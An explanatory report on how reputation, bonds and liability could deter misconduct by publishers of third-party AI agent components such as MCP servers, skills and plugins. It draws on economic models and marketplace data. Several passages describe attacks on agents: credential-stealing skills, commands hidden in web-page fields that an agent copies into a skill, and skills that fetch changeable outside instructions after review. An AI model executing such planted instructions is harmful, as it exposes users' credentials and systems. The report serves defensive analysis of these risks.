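# Reputation, bonds and liability as safeguards for third-party AI agent components

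## Agent components, and what their publishers stand to lose

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to act on a person's behalf by reading files, running commands, querying services and sending messages. An agent component is third-party software or instructions that an agent loads and uses. Strangers write many of these components, and a component often runs with the permissions of the person who installed it, so a dishonest or careless publisher can do a lot of damage.

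Besides inspecting the code, one defence is to make publishers lose something when they misbehave. They might lose the future business that a good reputation brings. They might lose a bond, which is money deposited in advance and forfeited for proven misconduct. Or they might have to pay damages under liability, a legal duty to compensate people for harm after it has happened. Certificate authorities are a long-running precedent on the web. Browsers accept their signatures as proof that an encryption key belongs to a given website.

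### Tool servers, skills and plugins

A tool server gives an agent new actions to take. The common standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A server offers tools that perform actions, resources that supply data and prompts that hold reusable instructions. The user lists servers in a configuration file, and the host program, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, connects to all of them when it runs. The model chooses among the tools by reading their descriptions, which the publisher wrote in ordinary language, so the publisher's wording can steer the agent before any of the publisher's code has run.

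Some servers run on the user's computer and others on the publisher's. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found that 43.6% of servers in the official MCP Registry ran only locally and 49.7% only remotely on 22 August 2026. A publisher can change a remote server at any time without the user installing anything.

A skill is a folder that contains written instructions in a file called SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts and reference documents. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the agent uses a short description to decide when a skill is relevant, loads the body only at that point, and can then run the scripts. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, found executable code in 44.3% of the skills on ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. The rest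 contained only text, which the agent also acts on.

A plugin is a bundle. It can contain skills, tool servers, additional agents and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments.

All of these can reach files, passwords and accounts because the agent can. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe how a user installs a skill by copying its folder to where the agent looks for it. The skill can then direct the agent, using whatever shell, files, network connection and credentials the agent already has. In 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, they found signs that half could run shell commands, 35% could read files, 31% could write them, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could get at credentials. These figures describe what the skills could do, and most of the skills were probably harmless.

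Skills have a field where authors list tools, but it offers little protection. In at least one major agent, listing a tool removes its confirmation prompt and leaves every other tool available. Only 770 of the 6,061 listings that Pandey and colleagues could parse filled in the field, and 59% of those understated what the bundle could do.

### One installation, step by step

A developer who uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, might want a plugin for drafting release notes and find a suitable one that a stranger hosts on GitHub. According to Anthropic's documentation, the developer first types a command that adds the stranger's marketplace, which registers a catalogue but installs nothing. The developer then opens the plugin's details, where recent versions of Claude Code list the commands, skills, hooks and servers inside, and chooses whether to install it for every project on their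 account, for one repository only, or for all collaborators on that repository. A reload command activates the plugin.

Some days later the developer asks for release notes. The agent matches the request to the skill's description and loads the instructions, which contain a command with a blank to fill, perhaps a version number. It fills the blank from the request or from some document it has read. As Li and colleagues explain, the host program runs the finished command on the developer's machine with the developer's privileges. It then inserts the output into the conversation, where it can influence the agent's next step. The developer may be asked to approve the command, unless the skill's author has pre-approved the tool.

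Claude Code can update marketplaces and their plugins in the background after it starts. This is on by default for Anthropic's official marketplace and off by default for third-party ones. If a user turns it on for a third-party marketplace, a plugin's code may change after someone has read it. Anthropic warns that plugins can execute arbitrary code with the user's privileges and that it "can't verify that they work as intended".

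### Open marketplaces and their size

Here, an open marketplace is one where anyone can publish without proving who they are. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes ClawHub as "open to publishing", with user reports, holds and account penalties as guardrails. A new publisher needs only a GitHub account at least one week old, according to a copy of the documentation at OpenClaw Lab. Claude Code requires even less. Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins* invites anyone to start a marketplace with a code repository or web address that hosts a correctly formatted file. The official MCP Registry verifies names through the internet's domain name system, according to Model Context Protocol documentation, but this only proves control of a domain and doesn't establish a person's identity.

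Some marketplaces are less open. Anthropic curates its official marketplace. Its community marketplace admits outside plugins after automated screening and pins each one to a specific version of the code.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found owner information on 99.82% of ClawHub listings. But the owner is an account, and one person can run many accounts that look independent (Sybil identities, in the security literature).

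The marketplaces are large and most are young. *MCP-Eco* collects 78,302 candidate server projects from directories, package registries and code search as of June 2026. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) covers 17 MCP marketplaces. Three of them are included here, along with the official registry and ClawHub.

| Marketplace | Contents | Listings | Date of count | Source |
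|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | skills | 68,096 | 14 July 2026 | Xiong and Zhang |
| MCP World | tool servers | 45,340 | 2026 | *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* |
| MCP Market | tool servers | 30,136 | 2026 | same |
| Official MCP Registry | tool servers | 24,135 | 22 August 2026 | Afsar |
| MCP.so | tool servers | 17,858 | 2026 | same as MCP World |

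These counts vary by source. Xiong and Zhang reconstruct 33,399 ClawHub listings for March 2026, while Li and colleagues counted 48,682 in the registry's public mirror that month. A listed component may also fail to run. Afsar drew 400 locally run servers at random from the official registry and tried to start each one once, without making repairs or supplying passwords. Only 195 completed the opening exchange with the client, and 150 failed it outright. Attention is also uneven, with the top tenth of ClawHub skills receiving 47% of some 62 million downloads and 78% of listings having neither a star nor a comment.

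### The parties

The publisher releases the component, the marketplace lists it, the agent's maker supplies the program that runs it, and the user installs it. One company can fill several of these roles, as Anthropic does with Claude Code and its official marketplace. Third parties who had no say in any of this may also be harmed, such as patients whose records are on a clinic's laptop, or a colleague who opens a malicious link sent from the user's account.

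Users have often agreed to terms with the agent's maker but not with the component's publisher. That makes them relying parties, people who depend on a component without a contract with its publisher. Marketplaces also take limited responsibility for the components they list. OpenClaw, for example, directs people who find a flaw in a third-party skill to the skill's publisher, because ClawHub does not maintain or patch that code.

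Economists call this the principal-agent problem: a principal delegates a task to someone whose motives differ and who may withhold information. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies the idea to AI and remarks that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda. A component's publisher may well have one, and the user sees only the agent, not the publisher.

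### Four kinds of failure

Some publishers are malicious from the start. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports 157 confirmed malicious skills in a snapshot of 98,380. A single actor was responsible for 54.1% of the activity, through mass-produced imitations of known brands. Pandey and colleagues point out that the researchers ran only the 4,287 skills that an earlier screening had marked as suspicious, so 157 is a minimum.

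Other publishers turn malicious after a period of good conduct. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, from August 2026, describes attackers who cloned existing skills and added credential-stealing code later. Outsiders cannot tell whether a publisher planned this from the start or gave in to temptation. A component can also become malicious without being edited. Hoppe's *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (2026) describes an experiment in which a security firm's skill sent agents to an outside web page for instructions, and the firm changed the page after the skill had passed review.

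Careless publishers mean no harm but can leave vulnerabilities for others to exploit. Li and colleagues confirmed 315 ClawHub skills in which input supplied by the agent can reach code that executes it. For example, a travel skill might take the name of a city. If an attacker hides a command in the city field of a web page, the agent could copy it into the skill, which would then run it. The researchers tried to exploit 22 such flaws in a sandbox and succeeded with 21. Outdated libraries pose less risk than their prevalence suggests. Of the skills with traceable dependencies, 49.6% relied on a version with a known vulnerability, but agent input could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of those.

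Blame is harder to assign than it looks from these numbers. When the researchers tested a live agent on 200 flagged skills, the planted command ran in 48.5% of cases, nearly always in the agent's command shell before the skill started. In 5.0% of cases, a flaw in the skill itself let the command through. So in most of the successful attacks, the fault lay in how the agent launched commands, which is the responsibility of the agent's maker.

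In the last case, someone hijacks an honest publisher's account. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports the firm AIR Security's finding that an attacker had used a stolen GitHub token to alter 20 real developers' repositories. Anyone who checked those developers' history would have found nothing wrong.

### Hidden quality

Users of open marketplaces cannot tell good tools from bad ones. The economist George Akerlof analysed this problem in 1970 using the example of used cars, where sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers do not. Suppose half of all sellers offer a sound tool worth $100 to a buyer and half offer a shoddy one worth $20. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $60. If a sound tool costs $70 to make, its makers leave the market. Buyers realise this, and the price falls to $20.

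Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, argues that agent protocols create a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. An MCP listing specifies how to call a tool but has no field for how often the tool answers correctly, so a reliable provider and one that exaggerates can publish the same listing. The paper presents a model without new measurements and addresses exaggerated competence rather than theft, but its reasoning also applies to theft because a thief can copy an honest listing for free. Where components are free, careful publishers miss out on users and attention rather than higher prices.

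Hidden quality poses two problems. The first, which economists call adverse selection, is choosing good publishers when users cannot see their quality beforehand. The remedies are signalling, where a good publisher does something that a bad one could not easily imitate, and screening, where the buyer runs a test. For screening, Mittal suggests sending a provider a task whose answer the caller already knows. The second problem, moral hazard, is keeping publishers good after users have come to rely on them. Passing a test is poor evidence about the quality of later updates. Reputation, bonds and liability mainly address this second problem, because they give the publisher something to lose.

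### The deterrence rule

A simple inequality captures that prospect. Misconduct is unprofitable, and a publisher who weighs the money will refrain from it, when

G < p × (V + B + D)

- G is the gain from misconduct. For theft it depends on the component's extractable value, meaning what the component could steal or divert at that moment with the access it holds.
- p is the chance that somebody catches the publisher.
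- V is the future business that the publisher then loses, valued in today's money.
- B is the bond that the publisher forfeits.
- D is the damages that victims actually collect. A judgment-proof publisher, one who cannot pay or whom the courts cannot reach, has a D of about zero whatever a judge awards.

Misconduct earns the publisher G for certain and costs it V + B + D with probability p, so the expected profit is G − p(V + B + D). Under the rule, this must be negative. The calculation assumes that the publisher keeps G even when caught and cares only about the average outcome.

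Suppose a publisher sells a bookkeeping skill whose future profits are worth $40,000. The publisher has posted no bond, and victims could collect $10,000 in court. A poisoned update would harvest credentials worth $15,000, with a 25% chance of getting caught. The expected loss is 0.25 × ($40,000 + $10,000) = $12,500, so the update would be profitable by $2,500 on average. A $20,000 bond would raise the expected loss to 0.25 × $70,000 = $17,500 and make the update unprofitable. Any bond above $10,000 would be enough, as would a detection rate above 30% with no bond.

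Mittal reaches a similar condition for agents that overstate their abilities: honest advertising is the best policy when the cost of keeping up the pretence, through tests and repeated dealings, exceeds the one-time gain. The deterrence rule splits that cost into parts that can be priced separately, but it simplifies by using a single p. Customers may desert a publisher on a rumour, while the holder of a bond requires proof and a court requires both proof and a defendant it can find, so p tends to be highest for V and lowest for D.

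For an anonymous newcomer with a week-old account, no customers, no deposit and no known address, V, B and D are all about zero, so the right-hand side of the formula is too, even if p is 100%. Detection can still help against such a publisher by stopping the theft before it yields anything, which lowers G, but the threat of punishment adds nothing. For a careless publisher, G is only the money saved by skipping tests, perhaps a few hundred dollars, and p is the chance that a flaw causes harm that somebody traces back to the publisher. When someone hijacks an account, V, B and D may all be large, but they belong to the publisher whose account was stolen.

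## How the prospect of future business deters misconduct

In the deterrence rule, V is the future business that a publisher loses when customers learn of misconduct. This penalty requires no court or deposit, because customers impose it by taking their business elsewhere. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workmen because customers trusted them with precious metals. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) explains why such extra pay can keep a seller honest, and *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) derives how large it has to be.

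### The quality premium

Klein and Leffler imagine a market without courts in which sellers care only about money. Buyers cannot judge quality before they buy, but they share what they learn at no cost, so a seller who cheats one customer loses every customer from the next period on.

Even under these ideal conditions for reputation, honest trade collapses at competitive prices. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, so honest sellers earn no profit, and a seller who cheats gains now without losing any future profit. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality, which they can check for themselves.

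The price therefore has to stay above cost. The derivation below follows the working-paper version of Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980). Suppose a seller makes one item per period, at a cost of c_H if it is good and c_L if it is bad, and the interest rate is r per period.

- A seller who stays honest earns price − c_H now and in every later period. In today's money that is (1 + r)/r × (price − c_H).
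- A seller who cheats earns price − c_L once and then nothing.

Honesty is at least as profitable when

(1 + r)/r × (price − c_H) ≥ price − c_L

Multiplying both sides by r puts the term r × price on each side, where it cancels. That leaves

price ≥ c_H + r(c_H − c_L)

The part of the price above cost, r(c_H − c_L), is the quality premium. Cheating would save the seller c_H − c_L once. The premium is the interest on that saving, and buyers pay it for as long as the seller does not cheat. Klein and Leffler liken it to "protection money".

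If a good item costs 10 to make, a bad one costs 2, and interest is 10% per period, the minimum premium is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, so the price must be at least 10.80. At that price, an honest seller's profits have a present value of 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, and a cheat makes 10.8 − 2 = 8.8, so honesty and cheating are equally profitable. At 10.50, honesty is worth only 5.5, while cheating makes 8.5. In the deterrence rule, G is the 8 saved by cheating, and V is the value of the lost stream of premiums, 0.8 / 0.1 = 8.

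Competitors cannot undercut this price, even though it is above cost, because buyers know that anyone charging less than 10.80 would gain by cheating. Shapiro assumes that newcomers must start at the price of the bad item. An honest newcomer sells an item that cost 10 for 2, loses 8, and then earns 0.8 a period, a stream worth exactly 8. A good name is therefore an investment with a normal return. In Klein and Leffler's version, sellers make this investment by buying things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a logo, an expensive sign or advertising. Buyers who see the spending can infer that the seller has a premium to lose.

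Quality checks reduce the premium. If a law or a marketplace excludes everything that costs less than 6 to make, a seller who cheats can save only 4, and the premium falls to 0.4. But buyers who were content with the cheapest version can no longer get it, a drawback Shapiro also analyses.

### Cheating that buyers rarely notice

Shapiro's working paper also covers buyers who discover the truth only some of the time. Suppose they notice a bad item with probability p. Cheating once saves c_H − c_L for certain, and with probability p it costs the seller the whole stream of premiums, which is worth premium/r. Honesty then requires

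premium ≥ r(c_H − c_L) / p

When p is 1, the premium in the example is 0.8, as before. When p is 0.1, it is 8, so an item that costs 10 to make must sell for 18. A seller who cheats every period until caught does no better than one who cheats once. At a price of 18, the repeat cheater makes 16 a period, with a 10% chance each period that the business ends. Those expected earnings have a present value of 88, the same as the honest seller's 8 a period.

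A premium of that size may exceed what good quality is worth to buyers. Klein and Leffler point out that buyers may then settle for the low-quality product, even though a price exists that would keep sellers honest.

Delay raises the premium in a similar way. If buyers always find out, but only after ten periods, the premium is 8 × (1.1¹⁰ − 1), or about 12.75. Infrequent purchases also raise it, because the relevant interest rate covers the whole gap between sales. At 10% a year, a product that people buy every five years needs a premium of about 4.9, compared with 0.8 for one they buy every year. A component that a user installs once and then forgets also needs a higher premium, unless the user pays by subscription or could easily stop using it.

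### From skimping to theft

Klein and Leffler rule out theft to keep their analysis simple, though they regard it as similar to fraud in its logic. Putting a stolen sum G in place of the cost saving gives

premium ≥ r × G / p

This is the deterrence rule with no bond and no damages, since V is premium/r. The size of G depends on the type of misconduct. A seller who skimps on quality can save no more than an honest product costs to make, so the gain is always smaller than the price. The gain from theft can be far larger than the price, because a skill that sells for $5 may run on a computer that holds the passwords to a company's bank account.

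The publisher of the bookkeeping skill could steal credentials worth $15,000 with a 25% chance of getting caught. Reputation alone would deter the theft if V were at least $60,000, or $6,000 a year at 10% interest. Each of 500 paying users would then have to pay $12 a year above cost, which is plausible. If the chance of getting caught were 2%, V would have to be $750,000, and each user would have to pay $150 a year above cost. More users would share this amount, but they would also give the publisher more to steal.

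V also shrinks if the publisher may not stay in business. A publisher who earns a premium of $4,000 a year and expects to continue indefinitely has a V of $40,000. If there is only an 80% chance each year of continuing to the next, V falls to about $10,700. Klein and Leffler describe the extreme case, in which everyone knows the date of the last sale. The seller will cheat on that sale because nothing follows it, so buyers will not pay a premium for it. That removes the seller's reason to be honest on the sale before, and so on back to the first. This reasoning fails if buyers know only that the seller will stop some day, although some of them will still buy on the seller's last day. An author who has privately decided to abandon a project is like a seller on its last day, and the component's users cannot tell.

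### Components given away free

Many agent components are free to install. An honest author of a free component maintains it without earning a premium, so V from sales is zero, however likely detection is. Authors risk no income if they stop testing updates, and they give up no sales if they accept a stranger's $5,000 offer for control of a popular skill.

Paid services may do little better when users cannot tell them apart, because careful work then earns no premium, as Mittal argues. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, found that platforms rarely offer credible certification that would reward dependable authors.

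Much free software is well made, although the theory, taken literally, implies that every free component will be as bad as users will tolerate. The usual explanation is that authors have other things to lose, such as a career, an employer's reputation, or a paid service that the free component helps to sell.

The reply is most convincing for companies. Suppose a firm charges for a hosted database and gives away the tool server that connects agents to it. The firm would lose its subscriptions after a theft through the free server, so its V is large even though the server earns nothing. In theory, however, according to Rasmusen's *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding* (2012), a firm can extend its reputation from one product to another only if it has a monopoly on at least one of them. This is probably because a competitive firm's premium is only just large enough to keep the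 firm honest about its existing product, which leaves nothing to deter misconduct with a second one.

For individuals, the deterrent effect depends on whether anyone connects the component with the person. Klein and Leffler count skills among the assets that a dishonest seller may be unable to use elsewhere. If a developer's good name brings in $20,000 a year more than the next best job would, it is worth $200,000 at 10% interest. If there is a 25% chance that employers will connect a theft with the developer's real name, the prospect of losing it deters thefts of up to $50,000. At a 1% chance, it deters thefts of up to $2,000. There is no deterrent if the developer publishes under an invented name that nobody can trace.

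Concern for their careers also does little to stop developers from being careless. An employer who would never hire a thief may still hire someone whose side project once had a security flaw, so a developer has little to lose by skipping tests. Such neglect may explain why some servers failed Afsar's start-up test, though others may have failed only because they lacked a password.

### Names that publishers can replace

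Klein and Leffler assume that buyers know who each seller is and that a seller caught cheating cannot return under a new name. On the internet, creating a new name may take a minute. A seller caught cheating then loses only the difference in value between the old name and a new one. If the publisher who earns a $4,000 premium each year could use a new account to win back half of that business in the first year and all of it after that, getting caught would cost the publisher $2,000 rather than $40,000.

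*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses what communities can do about this. In its model, a large group of players meets in random pairs each round. If both players cooperate, each gets 1 point. If both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can look up the history of every name. In each round, some players leave for good and newcomers replace them.

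When names are permanent, a mild rule keeps nearly everyone honest. Players cooperate with everybody, including newcomers, except those who broke the rule in the previous round. When players can change names freely, this rule fails because a player can cheat, take a new name and be treated as a newcomer. The players could agree instead that a single act of cheating ends cooperation for everyone. In theory that works, but one malicious player or one accidental mistake would then end cooperation across the whole community.

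The workable alternative is to make newcomers pay dues, meaning that they put up with sometimes being cheated by established players until they have a record of their own. A player who drops a bad name then has to pay the dues again, which deters cheating if the dues are high enough. But people who have done nothing wrong have to pay them too. If a tenth of the players leave each round, a player stays for ten rounds on average and would earn 10 points in a fully cooperative group. With dues, the average is about 9.5, because a newcomer loses about one point on arrival and wins back about half of it over an average stay by cheating later newcomers. Players who leave early lose more. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does substantially better.

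Friedman and Resnick's examples of dues include new eBay sellers accepting lower prices, and traders of collectible cards having to send theirs first if they have no reputation. A marketplace for agent components could restrict new publishers' components to a sandbox or delay their updates. ClawHub's requirement of a week-old GitHub account imposes very small dues, since an attacker can register a hundred accounts on the same day and wait a single week for all of them. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), which applies these ideas to AI agents that sell services, points out that an agent starting again must also rebuild demand, which can be slow even where creating the account is free.

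An entry fee serves the same purpose openly, but people differ in how much they can afford. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a unit of money matters a hundred times more to poor players than to wealthy ones, so a fee high enough to deter the wealthy keeps the poor out. For agent components, a fee would exclude people such as students and hobbyists, but a criminal who expects to steal thousands of dollars would pay it.

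Their preferred solution is an identifier that each person can obtain only once in a given community. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and signs the identifier without seeing it. They compare this method, called a blind signature, to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto the letter. The applicant can then prove that the identifier is genuine, but the intermediary cannot tell whose it is. Members can distrust everyone who lacks such an identifier and welcome newcomers who have one. This works only if someone checks identities reliably, and it would not stop a criminal from buying other people's identifiers.

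### What eBay sellers stood to lose

Some of the best evidence on how much a good name is worth online comes from the auction site eBay, where buyer and seller can rate each other as positive, neutral or negative after each sale. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) ran what they describe as the first randomised controlled field experiment on such a system. An established postcard dealer with a score above 2,000 prepared matched pairs of lots. The dealer offered one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under the established name and the other under one of seven new accounts. The service was the same throughout, and buyers gave no sign of having noticed the experiment.

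Across 198 pairs, the established name sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts 56%. Buyers were willing to pay the established name 8.1% more, or $1.23 on the median lot of $14.99. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to about 18%. Some of the premium may reflect buyers' own experience with the seller rather than the public score, since known past customers accounted for 24% of the bidding on the established name's lots but only 11% on the new accounts' lots.

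Whether 8.1% is enough to keep sellers honest depends on how much they could gain by cheating. The experiment did not measure this, but the figures allow a rough estimate. A dealer who took payment for a week's lots and shipped none of them would gain at most $14.99 per lot and afterwards lose $1.23 on each lot sold under a new name. Ignoring interest and unsold lots, the loss would outweigh the gain after about twelve weeks of normal trading. That would deter a dealer who planned to stay for years but not one who planned to leave next month.

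In a second experiment, the researchers gave three of the new accounts one or two negative ratings and compared them with clean accounts over 35 pairs. The clean accounts sold 16 lots and those with negative ratings sold 14, a difference well within chance. Prices showed no effect either, but with so few sales, the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. The listing showed only a total score, and the researchers suspect that buyers did not click through to the details. Negative ratings did help predict complaints, however. In an earlier sample of eBay sales by sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.71% of sales led to a complaint when the seller's record was clean, compared with 2.5% when it contained one earlier complaint.

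Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found a much stronger reaction. A typical seller's weekly sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and had much less impact. Sellers with poorer reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

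These findings are observational, so a seller's deteriorating service could have caused both the bad rating and the fall in sales. The pattern still fits the theory that sellers have less reason to protect a name once it has lost value, and least reason when they are about to leave. In an earlier version of the paper, Cabral and Hortacsu note that departing sellers may return under a new identity. They also describe sellers who build a good record by making purchases, one of several ways to fake a reputation.

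### Harm that users never trace

A buyer on eBay knows whether the postcards arrived and who sent them, but a user whose password has been copied may notice nothing for months, because the user still has the password. When money goes missing, the cause could be any of a dozen components, a phishing email or a breach at another company. Incompetence can be just as hard to see. Mittal describes an agent that returns a fluent but incorrect summary of a contract without any sign of an error, so the user doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

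Even when users notice a problem, other users have to hear about it. About half of eBay's buyers left feedback, which Resnick and colleagues attribute to courtesy because the buyers got no direct reward for it. Most ClawHub listings have received no response. The eBay experiments also suggest that a marketplace should show complaints in the listing itself, because many buyers will not look further.

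The prospect of future business works best against faults that users can see and that would drive customers away. If a paid server keeps crashing, customers will cancel, so the owner has good reason to fix it. If a paid component secretly copies passwords and only one theft in fifty is traced to its publisher, the prospect of losing future business deters the theft only if that business is worth more than fifty times what the publisher can steal.

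## When misconduct pays more the better the reputation

In the examples so far, the gain from misconduct, G, was a fixed sum. In practice, a publisher with a good name attracts more users, and those users expose more money, files and passwords to the component. A better reputation therefore raises G as well as V. Gatta and colleagues built a model to find out which grows faster.

### Fees or theft

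The paper models an AI agent that sells a service and can start again under a new name. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe its reputation. The level, F, is its average score, and the maturity, M, measures how much recent evidence supports that score. Together they set the volume, v, of business that customers entrust to the agent in each period. The numerical examples use v = √(F × M), so an agent with a perfect score but a maturity of 0.04 attracts a fifth of the maximum volume.

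In each period the agent either works honestly or steals. The two choices are worth:

- **Honest work:** f × v − cost of quality + β × (value of its reputation next period)
- **Theft:** θ × v − restart cost + β × (value of a newcomer's reputation)

An honest agent earns a fee, f, on each unit of volume and decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its later scores. A thief takes a share, θ, of the volume, pays to set up a new identity and begins again with almost no record. The discount factor, β, is what a dollar earned next period is worth today, about 0.91 at 10% interest per period. β is closer to 1 when customers come more often, because less time passes between sales. Gatta and colleagues also study a stake that the thief forfeits, but the results here are for an agent without a stake.

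The value of a reputation is the most that the agent can earn from then on, which depends on all its later choices. The calculation becomes simple if reputations change very slowly. Spending on quality then brings no benefit, and an agent that stays honest earns f × v in every period, which is worth f × v / (1 − β) in total. A theft brings in θ × v once. Each additional unit of volume therefore adds f / (1 − β) to the value of honesty and θ to the value of theft, so temptation rises with reputation when

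θ(1 − β) > f

In the paper's baseline, θ is 0.7 and f is 0.06, so the two sides are equal when 1 − β is 0.06 / 0.7. This makes β about 0.914, which corresponds to interest of 9.4% per period. A better reputation strengthens the agent's reasons to be honest if β is higher than this and weakens them if it is lower. These values are illustrative, and Gatta and colleagues leave tests against real market data to future work.

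In the deterrence rule, G and V both grow in proportion to v, so doubling an agent's business doubles both the temptation and the deterrent. The restart cost stays the same size, so it can deter an agent with little business but matters less as the agent grows.

### When theft is the better choice

A growing temptation to steal does not by itself make theft the better choice. The table below applies the slow-change formula to the paper's baseline, where restarting costs 0.05 and a newcomer's volume is 0.01. It compares an agent with a modest reputation (v = 0.2) and one with the best possible reputation (v = 1).

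| β | Honesty at v = 0.2 | Theft at v = 0.2 | Honesty at v = 1 | Theft at v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.240 | 0.101 | 1.200 | 0.661 |
| 0.91 | 0.133 | 0.096 | 0.667 | 0.656 |
| 0.90 | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.600 | 0.655 |

When β is 0.95, the advantage of honesty grows with reputation. When β is 0.91, it shrinks from 0.037 to 0.011, but honesty remains the better choice even at the highest reputation. When β is 0.90, theft becomes the better choice once v passes about 0.45, so an agent would work honestly while it was small and steal after it became successful.

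The formula is exact only if reputations do not change. Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model by computer. The point where theft becomes the better choice was close to the formula's when one period's results made up 0.1% of the agent's reputation, and moved further from it as that share rose towards 20%. At the higher shares, temptation could rise with reputation over some ranges and fall over others.

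The model also assumes that an agent always loses its reputation when it steals. If customers caught only one theft in four, an agent that stole would usually keep its income as well as the stolen money. With that detection rate, the baseline switch in the slow-change formula moves from a β of 0.914 to about 0.977, or interest of only 2.3% per period.

Reputation also affects how hard honest agents work. Gatta and colleagues find that, among agents that never steal, those with higher scores put no more effort into quality, and often less, because further improvement brings in less new business. A longer record has the opposite effect, since customers respond more to a good score when there is more evidence for it.

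### Keeping a damaged name

An agent caught stealing may not need a new identity. Gatta and colleagues compare an agent that has to restart with one that keeps its name but gets a worse score. If the damaged reputation is still better than a newcomer's, theft is at least as attractive to the agent that keeps its name as to the one that restarts. They prove this while holding the value of future business fixed. When they solved the full model numerically, theft was also generally the better choice at fewer reputation levels if the agent had to restart.

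Suppose an agent's level and maturity are both 0.9, so its volume is also 0.9, and each period's results make up a tenth of its reputation. If customers give it a score of zero for a theft, its level falls to 0.81 and its volume to about 0.86. It loses roughly 5% of its business, but would lose almost 99% if it restarted at a volume of 0.01.

A marketplace therefore imposes a mild penalty when it removes one malicious component but leaves the publisher's account and other listings in place. Closing the account is a harsher penalty, but how harsh depends on how easily the publisher can build up another account.

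### Free components and valuable access

Gatta and colleagues assume that honest agents earn a fee and that a thief can take no more than the business it handles. Many agent components break one or both assumptions, so the next two results extend the model.

For a free component, f is zero, so the condition θ(1 − β) > f holds for every β below 1. Temptation therefore rises with reputation, however patient the publisher is. Because honest work earns nothing, theft pays as soon as θ × v exceeds the restart cost, which happens at 7% of the maximum volume with the baseline numbers. The model ignores scruples, but f can represent the careers and paid products that authors of free software stand to lose. An author for whom these are worth 6% of volume would have the same incentives as the baseline publisher.

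The other extension concerns access. A payment agent can steal only the money that passes through it, so θ is at most 1, but θ has no such limit for a component that can access passwords. Suppose a calendar skill earns $1 a month from each user, and each user's passwords would sell for $50. If β is 0.99 per month, the future fees are worth $99 per user. Under the deterrence rule, honesty is more profitable only if the chance of getting caught exceeds 50 / 99, or about 51%.

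That figure is the same for 100 users as for 100,000. But a theft has fixed costs, such as writing the malicious code and finding a buyer for the passwords, so a thief may wait until there are enough users to cover them. The value of access can also jump without any change in reputation, for example when an accountant at a large company installs the skill. Users can reduce the temptation by denying the skill access to passwords, which lowers the gain from theft without affecting the fees.

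### Selling a good name

A publisher can also profit from a reputation by selling it. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, models firms whose only asset is their name. If customers cannot see that a firm has changed hands, good names always have buyers, and there is no stable outcome in which only good firms buy them. If only honest firms bought them, a good name would be proof of honesty, and dishonest firms would want one too.

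A seller who is about to retire has no future sales to protect, but Tadelis (2001), in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, finds that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure. The chance to sell their name could therefore give retiring sellers a reason to behave well to the end. However, Filipovich (2000) tested this idea in several theoretical economies and found that trade in names did not improve outcomes and could make them worse.

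Telling customers about the sale may not be enough either. In a model by Hakenes and Peitz (2004), customers see that the owner has changed and still trust the firm. Their trust is justified in that model because the new owner is also good.

Under the slow-change formula, the new owner will probably be a thief when θ(1 − β) > f, because a thief would then outbid an honest buyer. The same condition makes temptation rise with reputation. An honest buyer would pay up to f × v / (1 − β) for a name, while a thief would pay up to θ × v. At the baseline values with a β of 0.90, that is 60 cents per unit of volume from the honest buyer and 70 cents from the thief. If the component is free, an honest buyer has little reason to pay anything.

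Browser extensions, small programs that add features to a web browser, can become malicious after they are sold. QuickLens, which searched for images with Google Lens, appeared on 9 October 2025. Its developer offered it for sale two days later and it changed hands on 1 February 2026, according to VPN Central's *QuickLens Chrome Extension Turns Rogue with Script Injection Attack*. By then it had about 7,000 users and a "featured" badge from Google. On 17 February the new owner sent those users an update that could steal cryptocurrency wallet data, according to eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Push ClickFix Malware*.

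The Hacker News (2026) reported that ShotBird, a screenshot extension with 800 users that came from the same developer, also turned malicious after an apparent transfer. The security firm LayerX found a similar pattern in a separate group of extensions, where the malicious code arrived immediately after the transfers. Shortly before sending the updates, the attackers had registered the web addresses that controlled the code. This timing suggests they bought the extensions to misuse them.

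### The price of a trusted signature

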